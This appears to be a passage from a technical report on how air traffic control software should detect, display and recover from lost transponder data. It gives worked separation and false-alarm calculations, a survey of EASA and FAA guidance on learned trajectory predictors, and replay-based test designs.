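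### A crossing conflict ten minutes ahead

Aircraft A and B are flying at 450 knots at the same level, on routes that cross at a right angle. A will reach the crossing in 10 minutes and B 34 seconds later. The smallest distance between them will be

450 × (34 / 3,600) / √2 ≈ 3.0 nautical miles,

which is below the 5-mile minimum, so the planning tool lists a conflict. An error of 2.5 miles in A's position along its route changes this distance by up to about 1.8 miles. Even then the aircraft would pass less than 5 miles apart, if B's position is accurate.

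A's transponder now fails completely, and there is no radar that could detect A without it.

| Time since last report | Display | Short-term conflict alert | Ten-minute forecast | Warning to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s (current) | Normal symbol | Normal | Conflict listed | None |
| 15 s (coasting) | Coasting symbol with the age of the position | Continues with a 0.3 NM turn margin | Conflict listed with the age of A's data; no new clearance near A confirmed as safe | Coasting symbol only |
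| 30 s (lost) | Fixed marker at the last measured position; separate planned position 3.8 NM ahead | Off for A, with "no conflict alert" on its label | Conflict stays, marked "not monitored"; results showing A clear of other aircraft withdrawn | Distinct warning that names the flight |
| 60 s (lost) | Planned position 7.5 NM from the marker | Off for A | Unchanged | If the controller has not recorded an action, the planner and supervisor also get the warning |
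| 3 min (lost) | Planned position 22.5 NM from the marker | Off for A | Conflict stays until the controller enters a resolution; pilot reports update A's position and level | Stays visible until a track returns or the controller records another outcome |

The first update is missing at 6 seconds and the second at 12. The controller should ask the crew about their transponder at 12 seconds, so the warning at 24 seconds is for a controller who did not notice the coasting symbol.

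Nine and a half minutes remain before the crossing, which is enough for an orderly solution. The controller asks A's crew for their level and moves B, whose track will confirm whether it follows the instruction. Local rules may require 2,000 feet between the two if one has no working transponder. At 1,000 feet per minute, a 2,000-foot change that starts 60 seconds after the last report ends at 3 minutes, 7 minutes before the crossing.

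The same loss 90 seconds before a crossing would be much more dangerous. A warning at 24 seconds would leave 66 seconds, which is too short for a 2,000-foot change at that rate. When the conflict alert predicts a loss of separation involving a coasting aircraft, the software should give the loss warning at the second missed update. This would add few false warnings, because two missed updates rarely coincide with a predicted conflict. As a last resort, controllers could use 500 feet of vertical separation, which the SESAR Joint Undertaking lists as the immediate fallback when a centre loses all surveillance. A 500-foot change takes 30 seconds at 1,000 feet per minute.

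Radar changes the result, and the effect depends on the type of radar. In the table's middle column, only A's ADS-B position has failed, and secondary radar still receives A's transponder replies. In the last column, the whole transponder has failed, and primary radar detects A.

| Function | Secondary radar still works | Only primary radar works |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Unchanged at 5 s; radar shown as the source at 15 s and afterwards | Unchanged at 5 s; primary symbol with the retained identity at 15 s; level removed by 30 s |
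| Short-term conflict alert | Works throughout | Works on position; by 30 s it treats A as being at any level |
| Ten-minute forecast | Continues, with a wider range for speed | Continues, with the level marked "not monitored" by 30 s |
| Conformance monitoring | Continues for route and level | Continues for route only |
| Warning to the controller | Status message, no alarm | By 30 s, a warning that A's level is no longer measured |

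The entries for 30 seconds also apply at 60 seconds and 3 minutes. With secondary radar, the aircraft is in the alternative-source state and the controller can resolve the conflict as usual. With primary radar alone, the controller would still see a turn but not a descent. A level reported by the crew can reduce nuisance alerts from traffic far above or below, but it can become outdated as soon as the controller enters it.

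Planning tools may keep working in all of these cases. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, when a centre loses all surveillance, the short-term alert and the tactical tool go into a degraded mode, but the flight-plan-based planning tool still works. For one failed transponder, the Joint Undertaking advises giving the aircraft its own level and updating its progress from regular radio reports. Those reports can restore limited conformance monitoring, but if the crew report every 5 minutes, a deviation just after one report could go unseen for almost 5 minutes.

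### When reports return

A recovered feed may fail again within seconds. Requiring several good updates in a row makes the system less likely to switch back and forth. If each update arrives with probability p, the average number of updates needed to obtain n in a row is

(1 − pⁿ) / [pⁿ(1 − p)].

A healthy feed that delivers 97 percent of its updates takes an average of about 5.5 update intervals, or 33 seconds, to deliver five in a row. A faulty feed that delivers half takes 62, or just over 6 minutes. The rule therefore lifts the restrictions soon after the equipment has recovered, and keeps them in place much longer when it has not.

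Speed estimates also need time to settle if the track restarts from radar. Take a radar that updates every 8 seconds with a position error of 220 metres. The speed calculated from two returns has an error of

220 × √2 / 8 ≈ 39 metres per second,

which would become 12.6 nautical miles in a ten-minute forecast. A straight line fitted to five returns reduces the speed error to about 9 metres per second and the forecast error to 2.8 miles. Until then, the planned speed is probably a better starting point. ADS-B reports include velocity, so a track that restarts from them settles sooner. A learned predictor that uses a window of past reports may need about a minute of new data.

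The first position after a gap may be far from the predicted one because the aircraft turned. The software should treat a large difference as a possible deviation, not as a bad report. If another source confirms the position, the controller needs to know at once that the aircraft has left its route, even though the state is still recovering.

Once the controller has identified the aircraft again, the software recalculates every pair that includes it, since other flights may have changed course during the gap. The software can again show that the aircraft is clear of conflicts only after this recalculation.

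### Objections to the scheme

Controllers may ignore a new warning, as they did in France. The risk is serious, but the scheme should reduce the number of warnings because it reserves the distinct warning for flights still on the frequency and marks isolated misses only with the coasting symbol.

Whether it succeeds depends on the share of warnings that are real. With one update every 6 seconds, an aircraft has 600 updates an hour. If 3 percent go missing at random, four in a row will be missing about

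600 × 0.03⁴ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ times per flight hour.

If real transponder failures occurred at EASA's typical upper limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, there would be between two and three false warnings for each real one. The estimate for the French sector was 800 or more irrelevant markers per real failure.

Waiting for a fifth missed update would reduce false warnings to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and nearly all the remaining warnings would be real. Each warning would come 6 seconds later, in which time an aircraft at 450 knots flies 0.75 nautical miles. The lower rate would also just meet the SESAR Joint Undertaking's limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for nuisance alarms from its deviation tool. It lists loss of trust as one effect of such alarms. In practice, however, missed updates cluster behind terrain and in turns, so a provider has to measure the rate in its own airspace before choosing between four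 updates and five.

The scheme keeps the forecast for a lost aircraft for planning, warnings and a search, which answers the objection that withdrawing a forecast discards the best available estimate. That objection would hold if software deleted every forecast for the aircraft. The conflict between A and B would then disappear from the list after 24 seconds, just when the controller had more to do, and a planner might think that a colleague had resolved it. The scheme withdraws only the assurance that the aircraft is clear of others, because giving it requires knowing that the aircraft has not deviated. This has a real but limited drawback, which is that controllers will sometimes move traffic around an aircraft that was exactly where the forecast put it.

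The objection that a learned model may bridge the gap better than straight extrapolation is probably correct on average. But a model cannot learn from past reports that this aircraft's crew decided to divert 20 seconds after the last one. If 2 percent of similar flights deviate without any earlier sign, the best possible model assigns each of them a 2 percent chance of deviating. Its 95 percent region could miss every one of those flights and still be perfectly calibrated, provided that it contained 97 percent of the others:

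0.98 × 97% ≈ 95%.

A learned model can therefore replace the extrapolation used in the coasting state, or supply the range for a long forecast, if tests at the relevant data ages support it. It should not reset the data age, change the state or restore a result that shows the aircraft clear of others, because those steps need a measurement.

### European and US rules for learned predictors in 2026

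Europe has not yet finished its rules for learned systems in air traffic control. The most developed guidance is the non-binding Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It includes a worked example of a learned model that predicts climb and descent rates.

The guidance calls the conditions in which a learned component is meant to work its operational design domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, explain that EASA requires developers to show complete coverage of this domain, with no critical gaps. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, write that certification guidance also requires monitoring the conditions during operation and checking that they match the training data.

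For a trajectory predictor, the age of the data should be one of those conditions. A model trained on data with no gap longer than 12 seconds has not been shown to work after a gap of 30 seconds. Software can easily check for this by comparing the age of each input with the longest gap in the training and test data. If the age is greater, the system should use a simpler forecast whose limits are known. It should also check the pattern of gaps, since a model trained on gaps in the middle of its input window may fail when the newest reports are missing.

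*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's guidance gives developers only limited help in turning assumptions about a whole system into evidence about its learned part. A developer could define the domain by aircraft type, altitude and weather and omit data age.

Under EASA's concept paper, a spoken-language interface that can no longer understand its user well enough should announce that it is suspending speech, offer another means of interaction and confirm that the alternative is working. EASA considers simply muting the system unacceptable. By the same principle, a predictor must not silently drop an aircraft. The display would have to show that the forecast had stopped and what had replaced it.

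The guidance also suggests that an explanation could name the data sources behind an output, which would support marking a forecast with its source. But EASA expects special explanations only from Level 1B upwards, where a system helps a person to decide. It places an AI-enhanced conflict probe that analyses climb profiles in Level 1A, for which existing interface rules are enough. A learned predictor behind a familiar display might therefore need no new indication of data age, although a loss of data that the display doesn't show could mislead a controller just as easily.

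EASA is preparing formal rules and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work list air navigation service providers and controllers among those affected. EASA (2026) then proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposed issue adds advanced automation and further AI techniques, including reinforcement learning.

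In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described both texts as proposals. It suggests that regulators ask, among other things, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions and how the organisation will detect degraded performance and changes in the data after a system enters service. For a trajectory predictor, a regulator could make the first question more specific by asking for results at each data age.

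The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that continue learning in service. The roadmap is a non-binding plan. The FAA's binding text on fallback forbids controllers to use coast tracks to separate en-route aircraft, whether or not the software that produces the tracks uses machine learning.

### Tests on replayed traffic

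A provider can test the scheme by replaying recorded traffic with one aircraft's reports removed or altered. The replay should include the known kinds of failure as well as clean gaps.

| Change to the recording | Modelled on | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| All transponder data stop | France, 2023 | Lost after 24 s, or alternative source with primary radar |
| Position stops and altitude continues | Jamming | Position lost, altitude still current |
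| Positions continue in a straight line through a turn | Boeing 787 | Rejected where an independent source disagrees; otherwise a route alert and a query to the crew |
| Reports stop and return repeatedly | Central Europe, June 2014 | No return to current until five good updates in a row |
| A planned level replaces the measured one | Brazil, 2006 | Altitude keeps ageing |

Time to detection consists of the time from the last valid report to the warning and the time from the warning to the controller's first action. Providers can measure the first interval by replay, and should end it only when the warning appears on the controller's screen. The SESAR Joint Undertaking likewise measures surveillance performance through the whole chain, up to the controller's working position. Measuring the second interval requires simulator exercises with real controllers, at both busy and quiet times. Providers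 should report the slowest cases as well as the average, because one controller who never notices the warning matters more than several who respond a few seconds late.

To measure the rate of false loss warnings, the provider replays unaltered traffic and divides the number of warnings that needed no action by the flight hours. If no false warning occurs in H flight hours, the true rate is below about 3/H with 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating a rate below 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour therefore takes at least 7,500 flight hours, or just over three days with 100 aircraft in the air. A rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 180,000 flight hours, or 75 days at the same traffic level.

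For the coverage of stated uncertainty, testers can use the hidden-report test proposed for learned predictors, with a separate result for each data age. To estimate a coverage of 95 percent to within 1 percentage point, they need about

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 1,800 flights

at each age. Several samples from the same flight do not count as separate flights, because their errors are related. Climbing and descending aircraft need their own results, as turning ones do, and for learned models the testers should also count forecasts made from data older than any in the training set. That count should be zero.

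Missed conflict alerts are harder to test because real conflicts are rare. Testers can create more by shifting one recorded flight in time until it passes close to another. They first run the alert software with complete data, then run it again with one aircraft's reports stopping 10, 30 or 60 seconds before the alert would have appeared. Some alerts will still appear, perhaps later. Others will be missing, but the display will already show that the software has stopped checking the aircraft. The most serious failure is a missing alert without that indication. Even one such case should keep the system out of service until its developers have corrected the fault.
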